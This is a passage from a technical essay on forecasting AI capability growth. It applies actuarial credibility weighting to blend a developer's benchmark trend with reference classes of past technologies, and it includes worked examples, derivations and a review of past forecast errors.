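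Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. If so, the five misses are closer to one independent observation than to five. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre, adds that the comparison covered at most ten years and that nobody knows whether the faster pace will last.

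Other forecasts from the same period missed in the same direction. Berkeley Lab surveyed wind power experts in 2015, and within five years costs had fallen below even the low figures that the experts had given a 10% chance. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to battery prices of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024.

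Forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, although they have been too cautious about some other clean energy technologies. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast a range of risks and technologies. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven forecasting record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

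In an older example, Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are the energy technologies that succeeded, so a reference class made up of them will show forecasts that were too pessimistic. Correcting a 2022 hydrogen forecast for that pessimism would have made it worse.

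### Forecasts scored as right or wrong

Many studies of technology forecasts report only how many came true. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, clearly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later.

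*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38–39% of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at longer ones. To succeed, a forecast had to get the date right to within 30% of the horizon, so an event forecast for ten years ahead had to happen 7 to 13 years after the forecast.

If we assume that each technology progresses steadily towards some threshold, these success rates give a rough idea of the errors in growth forecasts. A technology that takes 13 years instead of 10 grew at 10/13, or 77%, of the forecast rate, and one that takes 7 years grew at 143%. If log errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard deviation of about 0.6 would put 38–39% of forecasts between those limits, and a typical miss would be a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. For horizons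 beyond ten years, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 1.8, or a factor of about six. Both figures probably overstate errors in speed, because events that never happened also count as failures.

Kott and Perconti scored 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020, made in the 1990s by five sources, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed and gave partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76, which looks far better than 14%. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

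Most of the gap between 0.76 and 14% could come from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone anywhere had a qualified working system by 2020, so one that arrived in 2005 scored as well as one that arrived in 2019. They also didn't count technologies that appeared but that no forecaster had predicted, which they call perhaps a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of judging vague forecasts. Under these rules, almost the only way to fail is to predict something that doesn't arrive, so nearly all the errors in this record are overestimates of progress. That is weak evidence about whether the forecasters were too optimistic overall.

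An earlier review also found that forecasts about information technologies did better than others. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but Kott and Perconti report that the figure was about 80% for computers and communication. Albright attributes this to computing's long trend of falling costs and rising capability, which was already established in 1967 and gave forecasters something reliable to extend. This is encouraging for AI forecasters, who also have a trend, although theirs is much shorter.

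### Forecasts about AI

The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress. By 2025, language models had scored much higher than expected on three benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. AI systems had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, across the four questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

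The four questions about language models are not independent tests, since a single unexpected advance could have settled all of them. Their probabilities also can't be converted into growth errors, because benchmark scores can't rise above 100%. The tournament is most useful for comparing methods. On the 38 questions resolved by then, which also covered energy and weapons, individual participants failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Many of those questions were about things that change slowly, which makes extrapolation look better. Still, the record shows a bias in human judgment about AI, and a forecaster shouldn't use that bias to raise a trend line.

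In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made predictions about AI progress over the following year that were precise enough to score. According to a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025, against a forecast of about $17 billion.

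On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR had reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure because progress might have sped up. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Within weeks of making the forecast, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

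The January forecast implied about 2.3 doublings from the starting point, and the revised forecast implied at least 4.4. The log ratio, ln(4.4/2.3) or +0.65, can't be recorded as the January forecast's error because the revised figure is also a forecast. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. On that measure, the January forecast looks nearly right and the revision too high. But the two sets of tasks aren't equivalent, and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks able to measure such long horizons. It is fairest to leave this forecast out of the reference class until the year is over, then score it on whichever tasks the forecaster had named in advance.

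AI forecasts have therefore erred in both directions. The tournament's forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, while Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 overestimated it. *AI 2027* had also overestimated it when its creators checked, although AI Futures Project found that AI coding had beaten its expectations over the previous three to five months. A forecaster who used only the tournament would raise every forecast of AI progress, while one who used only *AI 2027* would cut them by a third.

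### Choosing the members

Many technology records point in different directions, so a forecaster can produce almost any correction by choosing which ones to include. The best defence is to write down the membership rule before looking at the outcomes. Farmer and Lafond partly departed from this practice when they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the full records showed no clear improvement. Nobody could have identified those 13 at the start of their records. Dropping them suited a study of improving technologies, but it raises the average growth rate by about a fifth. Claude already has years of improvement behind it, so a fairer rule for forecasting its progress would include every technology that improved over the first five years of its record, whatever happened next.

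*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a more elaborate way to choose comparison technologies in advance. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and those ratings determine which earlier technologies it should resemble. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. The check covered only three technologies, and wide ranges overlap easily, but experts can rate technologies without knowing how the costs turned out.

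Members of the reference class must also measure the same kind of quantity as the forecast. *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* reports that the cost of building American wind farms fell by 7% with each doubling of experience, while the cost of their electricity fell by 15%. Applying the 7% rate to the 1982 cost of electricity gives a 2020 cost almost four times too high. Similarly, the falling price of using an AI model is a poor guide to the next model's capability. Rates based on performance suit a capability forecast better than rates based on cost. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites one set of performance rates, which Benson and Magee calculated for 28 fields of technology.

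Past forecasts should also match the current one in horizon and length of record. Anthropic's useful record covers only a few years, so the forecaster should compare its forecast with hindcasts from short records. Cutting a 30-year history of memory chips into short stretches can supply many of these, but the forecaster shouldn't count each stretch as a separate technology.

Failures are harder to find than successes because people stop collecting data on them. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken price and production figures, which excludes any product abandoned after five. A forecaster can partly make up for this by starting from old lists of promising technologies, such as Kahn and Wiener's, and tracing what happened to each. Nuclear power also belongs in the reference class. Its cost rose by 0.13 a year on the log scale in Farmer and Lafond's data.

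The reference class must exclude the developer whose progress is being forecast. The frontier trend of 0.55 units a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes several Claude models, so blending it with Anthropic's own trend of 0.48 would count those models twice and make the two figures seem to agree more than they do. For a forecast about Anthropic, a class of AI developers should include only other companies' models, with a separate trend for each company.

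Part of the spread between members is measurement noise, which the forecaster has to remove to get τ². Among the 48 slower technologies in the table above, noise in the estimated growth rates accounts for roughly half the variance. This rough estimate uses each technology's yearly scatter and length of record, and it treats the years as independent. If the noise were left in, the technologies would seem more varied than they are, and the developer's own trend would get too much weight. Hindcast errors need the same correction because they include the noise in the trend line that produced each forecast, and s² in the credibility formula already includes the developer's version of that noise.

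### Does any past technology resemble AI?

Even with careful rules, data can't settle which reference class to use. Claude is an information technology, a commercial product, a piece of software and a heavy user of electricity, and each description puts it in a different class. Choosing computer hardware instead of the 48 slower technologies raises the typical growth rate almost eightfold. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn raised it for insurance, where one person belongs to many groups with different death rates.

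The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every major account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. In his view, probabilities are always relative to a condition. The growth to expect given that Claude is like hardware and the growth to expect given that it is like an average technology are both legitimate figures, but neither is *the* expected growth of Claude. This clarifies the concept but doesn't tell a forecaster which figure to use. Hans Reichenbach had earlier advised using the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics, but for AI the narrowest classes have only a handful of members.

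Credibility weighting gives some protection here because it puts little weight on the mean of a broad and varied class. But it puts a lot of weight on the mean of a narrow class whose members agree, even if the developer doesn't belong in that class, and then the forecast can be worse than the developer's trend alone.

The best argument for using past technologies is that very different ones have followed the same pattern. Nagy and colleagues found that computers and beer production both improved roughly exponentially, though computers improved faster. Their statistical model treats each technology as a draw from a common population, as credibility theory treats each policyholder. People close to each technology could have named reasons why it was special, yet the pooled forecast errors were still fairly predictable. Past technologies had sudden changes of pace too. *From Sputnik to Starship*,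 a study of space launch costs, reports evidence that costs began to fall faster with experience after about 2010. A reference class that includes such cases already allows for some acceleration. The data also include the histories of chips and power stations, which AI depends on.

The best argument against using this reference class for AI is that AI can do research on AI. Technologies like solar panels don't design their own successors, so adding more of them to the class gives no information about what happens when a technology takes over the work of improving itself. Computers are the closest precedent, since engineers have long used them to design better ones, and their record gives reason to doubt forecasts that assume a constant exponential rate. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may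 hold only over about 50 years or less.

The objection is a good reason not to take a typical growth rate from chemicals or solar panels and expect AI to move towards it. It is a weaker reason not to use the errors of past short-term trend forecasts, because over a year or two even computing stayed close to an exponential path. These errors remain a reasonable guide to ordinary misses, but they probably understate the chance that progress will be much faster than forecast. Other AI developers are the only reference class that would share the feedback, if it exists. But there are few of them, and they use similar chips and methods, so a surprise at one is likely to occur at the others too.

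## Calculating the weight

In terms of the sampling variance s² and the between-member variance τ², the credibility weight with the smallest mean squared error is

Z = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Deriving this takes a few lines of algebra. Estimating τ² is much harder, especially when the reference class has only a handful of members.

### Deriving the formula

Let g be the developer's true growth rate, which nobody can observe directly. The developer trend b misses g because of sampling error, and the reference mean m misses it because the developer isn't a typical member of the class. The blend's error is a weighted sum of the two misses:

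Zb + (1 − Z)m − g = Z(b − g) + (1 − Z)(m − g)

The next step is to square this error and average it over all the developers and records the forecaster might have faced. The average of (b − g)² is s², and the average of (m − g)² is τ². Squaring also produces a term that multiplies the two misses together, but it averages to zero as long as the sampling error averages zero for slow and fast developers alike. That leaves

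mean squared error = Z²s² + (1 − Z)²τ²

A higher Z lets in more noise from the developer's record but relies less on the developer being typical. At the best Z, the derivative is zero:

2Zs² − 2(1 − Z)τ² = 0

Solving for Z gives the formula at the top. The second derivative, 2(s² + τ²), is positive, so this is a minimum.

The proof in *Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) starts with an estimate made up of any constant plus any multiple of the observed average. It then shows that the best constant is (1 − Z)m, which derives the rule that the two weights add up to 1 instead of assuming it. Dean also gives a more intuitive version, which weights each estimate in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. If s² is a third of τ², the developer trend gets three times as much weight as the reference mean, and Z is 0.75.

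Substituting the best Z into the error formula gives a mean squared error of Zs², so Z is also the share of the developer trend's squared error that remains after blending. Blending removes half of the squared error at Z = 0.5 but only a tenth at Z = 0.9. Removing a tenth lowers the typical error by about 5%, which may not justify the work of building a reference class.

### What plays the part of n

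The insurance formula, Z = n / (n + K), is the same thing in different notation. If one year of claims has variance σ², the average of n years has variance s² = σ²/n. Substituting this and multiplying top and bottom by n/τ² gives

Z = n / (n + K), where K = σ²/τ²

For a slope, s² is the residual variance around the trend line divided by the sum of squared deviations of the release dates. Calling that sum D and the residual variance σ², the same substitution gives

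Z = D / (D + K), where K = σ²/τ²

A wider spread of release dates raises the weight Z, as more years of claims do in insurance. The six Claude models fitted earlier have D = 2.32 and σ² = 0.00146. If the true growth rates of other AI developers had a standard deviation of 0.1 units a year, an invented figure, K would be 0.146 and Z would be 0.94. The last three models alone have D = 0.17, so with the same scatter around the line their Z would be 0.54.

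As the period of data gets longer, the credibility of a slope grows much faster than that of an average. Starting from Z = 0.5, doubling the years of claims would raise an insurer's Z to 0.67. If a developer kept releasing models at the same pace for twice as long, D would be about eight times as large and Z would rise to 0.89.

This holds only for the part of s² that comes from scatter around the line. Uncertainty about which benchmarks to use doesn't shrink as the record gets longer, so it limits how high Z can go. If that uncertainty alone contributes as much variance as τ², Z cannot exceed one half.

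### The assumptions

The derivation doesn't require growth rates or errors to follow a normal distribution, and b doesn't have to be a simple average. It can be a fitted slope, provided it meets the other conditions. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007), which applies credibility to bank losses, also uses fitted parameters as inputs.

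One condition is that, before looking at the developer's record, the forecaster has no reason to expect its growth to be above or below m. A forecaster who already believes AI developers improve faster than the technologies in the class should change the class or adjust m, because the formula doesn't correct for this.

The developer's true growth rate must also stay constant, both over the record and into the forecast period. Bühlmann's term for this is "homogeneous in time". Dean calls it a major assumption that is "easily violated in practice", for example when a young driver improves with experience.

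Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, so s² tends to rise with the growth rate. The formula still gives the best single weight for the class if s² is the class average, but a miss of a given size counts equally for slow and fast members. Where rates vary enormously, Dean suggests taking their logarithms first, so that the method minimises percentage errors. This works only if every member of the class improved.

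The proof treats m, τ² and s² as known. Dean points out that when they are estimated, the blend is no longer guaranteed to have the smallest error.

### When the blend is the full Bayesian answer

A Bayesian forecaster would start with a full distribution of growth rates for the class, update it using the developer's record, and take the mean of the updated distribution. Credibility weighting gives exactly the same answer when the true rates and the sampling errors are both normally distributed. In that case, the updated distribution of g is also normal, with variance Zs².

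Actuaries call this "exact credibility". Dutang, Goulet and colleagues list other pairs of distributions for which it holds, including Poisson claims with gamma-distributed rates, in *Credibility theory features of actuar*. More generally, the two methods agree whenever the Bayesian answer is a straight-line function of the data, according to *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter that Dean first drafted.

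The credibility formula and a full Bayesian forecast can disagree noticeably when the reference class contains distinct clusters. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the improving technologies average 0.11 a year on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.15, but most of them are near 0.06, and computer hardware averages 0.47. For a new technology with a measured rate of 0.45 and a standard error of 0.05, the formula gives Z = 0.9 and a forecast of 0.42, if 0.15 and 0.05 are treated as the true spreads. A Bayesian who modelled the clusters separately would conclude that the technology almost certainly belongs with the hardware and would forecast about 0.45. It's better to split a reference class that has a gap in the middle than to rely on one mean and one variance.

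### Estimating the variances from the class

The standard way to get τ² is to measure how much the members' trends vary and subtract the part that noise explains:

τ² = observed variance of the trends − average sampling variance

In this invented example, five past technologies grew at 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 doublings a year, and their sampling variances average 0.045. The reference mean is 1.0. The squared deviations from it add to 0.90, and dividing by four (one fewer than the number of technologies) gives an observed variance of 0.225. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.045 leaves τ² = 0.18.

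Now take a developer whose trend is 1.8 doublings a year, with s² = 0.06. Its weight and forecast are

Z = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75

forecast = 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.6 doublings a year

Over two years, capability would grow about 9-fold at the blended rate and 12-fold at the developer's own rate. Blending reduces the typical error in the growth rate from 0.24 to 0.21 doublings a year.

Real technologies have records of different lengths and quality. Bühlmann and Straub's version of the method handles this by weighting each member according to how much data it has. For growth rates, the natural weight is D, the spread of dates behind each trend. The steps are:

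1. Fit a trend to each of the r members and record its slope bᵢ and its Dᵢ.
2. Pool the scatter around all the trend lines into a single residual variance, σ². Pooling helps because three or four points say very little about their own scatter.
3. Calculate the average slope b̄, weighting each member by Dᵢ.
4. Estimate the between-member variance, writing D for the sum of the Dᵢ:

τ² = [Σ Dᵢ(bᵢ − b̄)² − (r − 1)σ²] / (D − ΣDᵢ²/D)

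5. Give each member its own credibility, Zᵢ = Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + σ²/τ²), and recalculate the reference mean as m = ΣZᵢbᵢ / ΣZᵢ.

Suppose the five technologies have the same growth rates as before, but the two slowest have the longest records. Let D be 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1, from slowest to fastest, and let σ² be 0.09. The data-weighted average is only 0.78, because the long records get the most weight. The other steps give τ² = 0.145 and a reference mean of 0.94. The developer at 1.8 now gets Z = 0.71 and a forecast of 1.55.

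Recalculating the mean in step 5 matters because a long record makes a technology's own growth rate more certain but doesn't make it more typical of the class. If τ² is large compared with the noise, all the members should count almost equally, however long their records are. If τ² is close to zero, the members have nearly the same underlying rate, and the ones with more data should get most of the weight. Weighting by Zᵢ adjusts between these extremes.

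Dutang and colleagues describe the Bichsel–Straub estimator, an alternative estimate of τ². It averages the squared deviations using the credibilities Zᵢ as weights. Because the credibilities depend on τ², a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the estimate stops changing. The result matches the Bühlmann–Straub estimate when every member has the same amount of data.

With unequal data, the two estimates can differ widely. Dutang and colleagues reproduce a data set of average injury claims in five US states over 12 quarters, in which the largest state has 24 times as many claims as the smallest. Using the state averages, Bühlmann–Straub gives a between-state variance of about 89,600, and the alternative gives about 64,400. The weights differ less, with the smallest state's credibility falling from 0.73 to 0.66 and the largest state's staying at about 0.98.

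### Regressing later growth on earlier growth

A forecaster can also estimate Z without the variances, from how well past growth predicted later growth. The forecaster measures the growth trend of each member of the class in an earlier and a later period, then fits a straight line to the pairs, with earlier growth on the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is the estimate of Z.

The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two measurements divided by the variance of the earlier one. If noise in the two periods is independent, the measurements share only the member's true rate, so their covariance is τ². The variance of the earlier measurement is τ² + s², so the expected slope is about τ² / (τ² + s²), which is Z. A slope of 0.75 would mean that technologies that were 1 doubling a year faster than average in the earlier period were, on average, 0.75 doublings a year faster in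 the later one.

In *A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities*, Mahler estimates the weight by regression on simulated policyholders. In one example, 50 policyholders have an expected 10 claims a year and 50 have an expected 15. Regressing each policyholder's second-year claims on their first-year claims gave a slope of 0.40, while the correct weight was one third. In a larger example, Mahler ran ten simulations of 200 policyholders of four types. The correct weight was 71.4%, and the ten estimates ranged from 63.4% to 77.8%.

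The method therefore needs many members. With equal noise in both periods, the usual formula for the error of a regression slope gives a standard error of roughly √((1 − Z²)/(r − 2)) for r members. This is 0.05 for Mahler's 200 customers, which fits the range of results. For a true weight of 0.75, it is 0.09 with the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. With only five technologies, it rises to 0.38, which is too large to be useful.

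When the list of technologies is long, regression is attractive because it doesn't assume that growth rates stay constant. If the technologies' true growth rates drift between the two periods, earlier growth predicts later growth less well and the regression slope falls. The variance formula doesn't account for this drift, so it would give the developer's trend too much weight.

The earlier periods need to resemble the developer's record. A slope estimated from ten-year trends would be too high for a developer with two years of data, because ten-year trends are much less noisy. The earlier and later periods also shouldn't share a data point. If one model's score ends the earlier period and starts the later one, an error that makes the score too high will raise the first trend and lower the second. This creates a false impression that fast growth tends to reverse, which makes Z too low.

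Dean mentions a closely related method, which is to choose the K that would have given the smallest errors in past uses of the formula. The forecaster calculates what the blend would have predicted for every member at different values of K and compares the predictions with what happened. Because a single K determines every member's weight, this method can combine members with short and long records, unlike a separate regression for each length of record.

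### Judging how predictable growth is

When there is no usable data on other technologies, or none on the developer's scale, the forecaster has to choose the weight by judgment. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for this in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that became a 1979 paper. They wanted to correct experts' habit of making forecasts as extreme as their impressions.

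In one of their examples, an editor reads a novel and finds it more impressive than 19 out of 20 similar books. If asked, the editor will probably predict that its sales will also be in the top 5%. But book sales are hard to predict, so the best forecast is somewhere between that prediction and the average for similar books. If the editor's past impressions had been unrelated to sales, the best forecast for every book would be the average, however good the book seemed.

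The procedure has five steps. The expert chooses a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive forecast, assesses how predictable the outcome is, and moves the forecast towards the class average accordingly. With no predictability, the corrected forecast is the class average. With perfect predictability, it is the intuitive forecast. The straight-line rule that connects these two extremes is

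corrected forecast = class average + r × (intuitive forecast − class average)

where r measures predictability from 0 to 1. This is the credibility formula with r in place of Z and the intuitive forecast in place of the developer trend.

For a measured trend, the weight Z depends on what r measures. If r is the correlation between a technology's measured growth in one period and the next, and both periods are equally noisy, Z equals r. If r is the correlation between measured growth and the *true* growth rate, Z equals r². In the five-technology example, the correlation with true growth is 0.87. Mistakenly using 0.87 as the weight, instead of its square, would raise the forecast from 1.6 to 1.69.

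Few people have reliable intuitions about correlations, so comparing pairs of technologies may be easier. If one technology grew faster than another in the last two years, how often would it also grow faster in the next two? With normal distributions, an answer of 50% corresponds to r = 0, 67% to r = 0.5 and 77% to r = 0.75.

Judgment is the weakest basis for a weight. Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had systematically tested it. They argued that people rely mainly on evidence about the particular case even when it is "scanty and unreliable". A forecaster who has spent weeks studying Claude's benchmark scores will therefore probably set Z too high. Writing down the answer about pairs before fitting the developer's trend would help.

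### How much an imprecise weight costs

A rough weight is often good enough. Mahler plots the expected squared error against the weight and gets a parabola with its lowest point at the best Z. The bottom of a parabola is nearly flat, so small mistakes cost very little. In the five-technology example, the figures are:

| Weight on the developer trend | Forecast (doublings a year) | Mean squared error |
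|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.180 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.060 |

An error in the weight increases the expected squared error of the forecast by (τ² + s²) times the square of the error in the weight. Here, a weight that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.0024, or about 5%. With these values, equal weights give the same expected squared error as the developer trend alone.

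Setting Z much too low can do more harm than setting it much too high. Ignoring the reference class gives a mean squared error of at most s², which the forecaster can at least partly estimate from the developer's record. Ignoring the developer gives an error of τ², which could be many times larger. A forecaster who has little idea what τ² is should therefore lean towards a high Z.

### What goes wrong with few members

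Five technologies are too few to measure τ² well. If growth rates and sampling errors are normally distributed, the observed variance of 0.225 gives a 95% interval of 0.08 to 1.86 for the true variance. After subtracting the noise, τ² could be between 0.04 and 1.81. Z could then be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.97, and the forecast from 1.3 to 1.8 doublings a year.

The estimate of τ² can be negative. Suppose the five technologies had grown at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 doublings a year, with the same sampling variance of 0.045. Their observed variance would be 0.025, which is less than noise alone should produce, so the formula would give τ² = −0.02. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. That makes Z zero, and the forecast for the developer becomes 1.0, even though its own trend of 1.8 is more than three standard errors higher.

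Negative estimates of τ² are not rare. If the true τ² is 0.18, five members will produce one about 6% of the time and three members about 18%. If the true τ² is 0.045, the same as the noise, those rates rise to 26% and 39%. The developer should then get a weight of 0.43, but a forecaster using five members would give it no weight about a quarter of the time.

The actuarial texts differ on how to handle a negative estimate of τ². Dean's 2005 study note gives an example in which one policyholder made 0, 3 and 0 claims and another made 2, 1 and 2. The estimate is −1/3, and Dean considers a weight of zero reasonable because the data contain no evidence that the two policyholders differ. Bühlmann and colleagues also set the weight to zero. But *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* concludes that when the estimate is negative, the method can't supply the values the formula needs.

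The more cautious reading suits technology forecasting better. Failing to detect differences among five technologies is weak evidence that there are none, and few people would believe that very different technologies all improve at exactly the same underlying rate. Setting τ² to zero also discards the only direct evidence about the developer.

### Allowing for an uncertain mean

With few members, the reference mean is uncertain too. The average of r members has a variance of about (τ² + average sampling variance)/r, which is 0.225/5 = 0.045 for the original five technologies. This error comes on top of the developer's own difference from the class, so it adds to τ² in the formula. Writing v for the variance of the mean, the same derivation gives

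Z = (τ² + v) / (τ² + v + s²)

For the developer at 1.8, Z rises from 0.75 to 0.79 and the forecast from 1.6 to 1.63. The mean squared error rises from 0.045 to 0.047. The correction is small here, but it matters more when τ² is close to zero. In the tightly grouped class, where the estimate of τ² was negative, v is about 0.009 even if the technologies all have the same true rate, so the developer would get a weight of 0.13 instead of zero. That is still very low, because v covers only the uncertainty in the mean, not in τ².

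### A prior on τ², and a range of weights

A better remedy is to put a prior on τ², which means listing plausible values and giving each a probability before looking at the class. The data then update those probabilities, and the final weight is an average over all the values. Zero can be one of the values, but a few similar growth rates can't make it certain.

The table applies this to the tightly grouped class. The calculation starts with four equally likely values for τ, the standard deviation of true growth rates, and uses normal distributions. The weights include the correction for an uncertain mean.

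| τ (doublings a year) | Starting probability | After the five technologies | After adding the developer's trend | Z if this τ is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 58% | 25% | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 33% | 41% | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 8% | 30% | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1% | 4% | 0.93 |

The five similar growth rates make small values of τ more likely. But a developer at 1.8 would be very surprising if τ were only 0.1, so its trend shifts probability back towards larger values. The average weight is 0.53 and the forecast is 1.43, compared with a forecast of 1.0 when τ² was cut to zero. For the original, more varied class, the same prior gives a weight of 0.81 and a forecast of 1.65, close to the simple answer of 1.6.

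The prior on τ matters when the class is small, so the forecaster should say where it came from. Other reference classes are a good source if they use the same scale. The forecaster should also choose the prior before seeing the developer's trend, because a forecaster who wants a high forecast could otherwise get one by making large values of τ more likely.

A simpler option is to calculate the forecast with a low, a middle and a high weight and publish all three. For the original class, weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give forecasts of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.72 doublings a year. If all three forecasts lead to the same decision, there is no need to estimate τ² more precisely. If they don't, readers can see that the conclusion depends on τ², which five technologies are too few to estimate precisely.

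Adding a second, broader class can also help. Bühlmann and colleagues give the example of a bank estimating how quickly the probability of a large loss falls as its size increases, for each of ten loss categories. Each category's own estimate gets a weight of about 0.45, and the rest goes to the bank's overall average, 3.16. But ten categories don't determine that average very precisely, so it gets a weight of 0.78, and an assumed industry average of 5.0 gets the other 0.22. The blended average is 3.56, and the category estimates then move towards 3.56 instead of 3.16.

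An AI forecaster could do the same, using other AI developers as the inner class and past technologies as the outer one. The few developers would set the reference mean, but the much longer list of technologies would keep it from depending too heavily on them. Both classes would have to be measured on the same scale, so the forecaster would need a unitless quantity, such as the ratio of each member's later growth to its earlier growth.

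## Weighting when the developer's growth rate changes

The basic credibility weight assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate changes, the developer's older models are poor evidence of current progress, and the forecaster must decide how much of the record to trust. Actuaries have faced versions of this problem since the 1970s, when they began to apply credibility weighting to rising claim costs.

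### Blending the level and slope of a line

A trend line has a level as well as a slope, and both can differ from the average for the class. Hachemeister (1975), in *Credibility for Regression Models with Application to Trend*, extended credibility to whole lines. The formula looks familiar:

blended line = Z × own line + (1 − Z) × class line

Here each line is described by two numbers, its level and its slope, and Z is a two-by-two matrix of weights. It plays the same role as τ² / (τ² + s²) but also accounts for correlation between errors in the level and errors in the slope, so a gap between the two lines' levels can change the blended slope.

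That can produce strange results. *Credibility in the Regression Case Revisited* (Bühlmann and Gisler, 1997) gives a small example in which the class line starts at 100 at time zero and rises by 10 a period. One member's own line, fitted to five observations, starts at 70 and rises by 7. Any sensible blend of the two slopes should lie between 7 and 10, but Hachemeister's formula gives 3.7.

The cause is the choice of time zero, which falls before the first observation. A fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, so noise that tilts it upwards also lowers its starting point. In this example, the errors in the starting point and the slope have a correlation of −0.9. The example also assumes that true starting points vary little between members, so the formula treats most of the 30-point gap in starting points as noise. Noise that lowered the start would also have raised the slope, so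 the formula estimates a true slope well below the measured 7. The gap in starting points accounts for 4.3 of the total reduction of 6.3 from the class slope.

Bühlmann and Gisler solve this by measuring the level at the centre of the data, where errors in level and slope are uncorrelated. Level and slope then each have their own ordinary credibility formula, and the slope gets the weight D / (D + K) from the previous section. In the example, that weight is 0.38 and the blended slope is 8.8.

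The remedy works because, besides moving time zero, it changes an assumption about members' slopes. Hachemeister's version, as applied in the example, assumes the slopes are unrelated to members' levels at time zero, while the new version assumes they are unrelated to members' levels at the centre. Moving time zero without changing this assumption wouldn't change the answer.

The difference matters with real data too. Dutang and colleagues fitted both versions to the five-state injury claims described earlier. For the state with the fewest claims, the original version gave a forecast of 1,507 for the average claim in the next quarter, which is lower than the forecasts from both the state's own line (about 1,540) and the line for all five states (about 1,890). The centred version gave 1,597, which is between those two.

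A capability forecaster can avoid the problem by blending only the slopes. When Bühlmann and Gisler treated the level as almost completely unknown in advance, the blended slope was 8.8 wherever they put time zero. Blending only the slopes suits AI because a developer's level on the AECI has no counterpart in the history of solar panels.

### Updating the weight as the rate drifts

A growth rate can also change gradually. Venter sets out a method for this case, which Gerber and Jones published in 1974. Applied to growth rates, it assumes that each year brings a new measurement with noise variance v, and that between years the true rate moves up or down by a random amount with variance d. The forecaster then updates the estimate every year:

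new estimate = Z × latest measurement + (1 − Z) × previous estimate

The first estimate is the reference mean, and the first weight is the usual τ² / (τ² + v). After that,

next Z = (Z + J) / (1 + Z + J), where J = d/v

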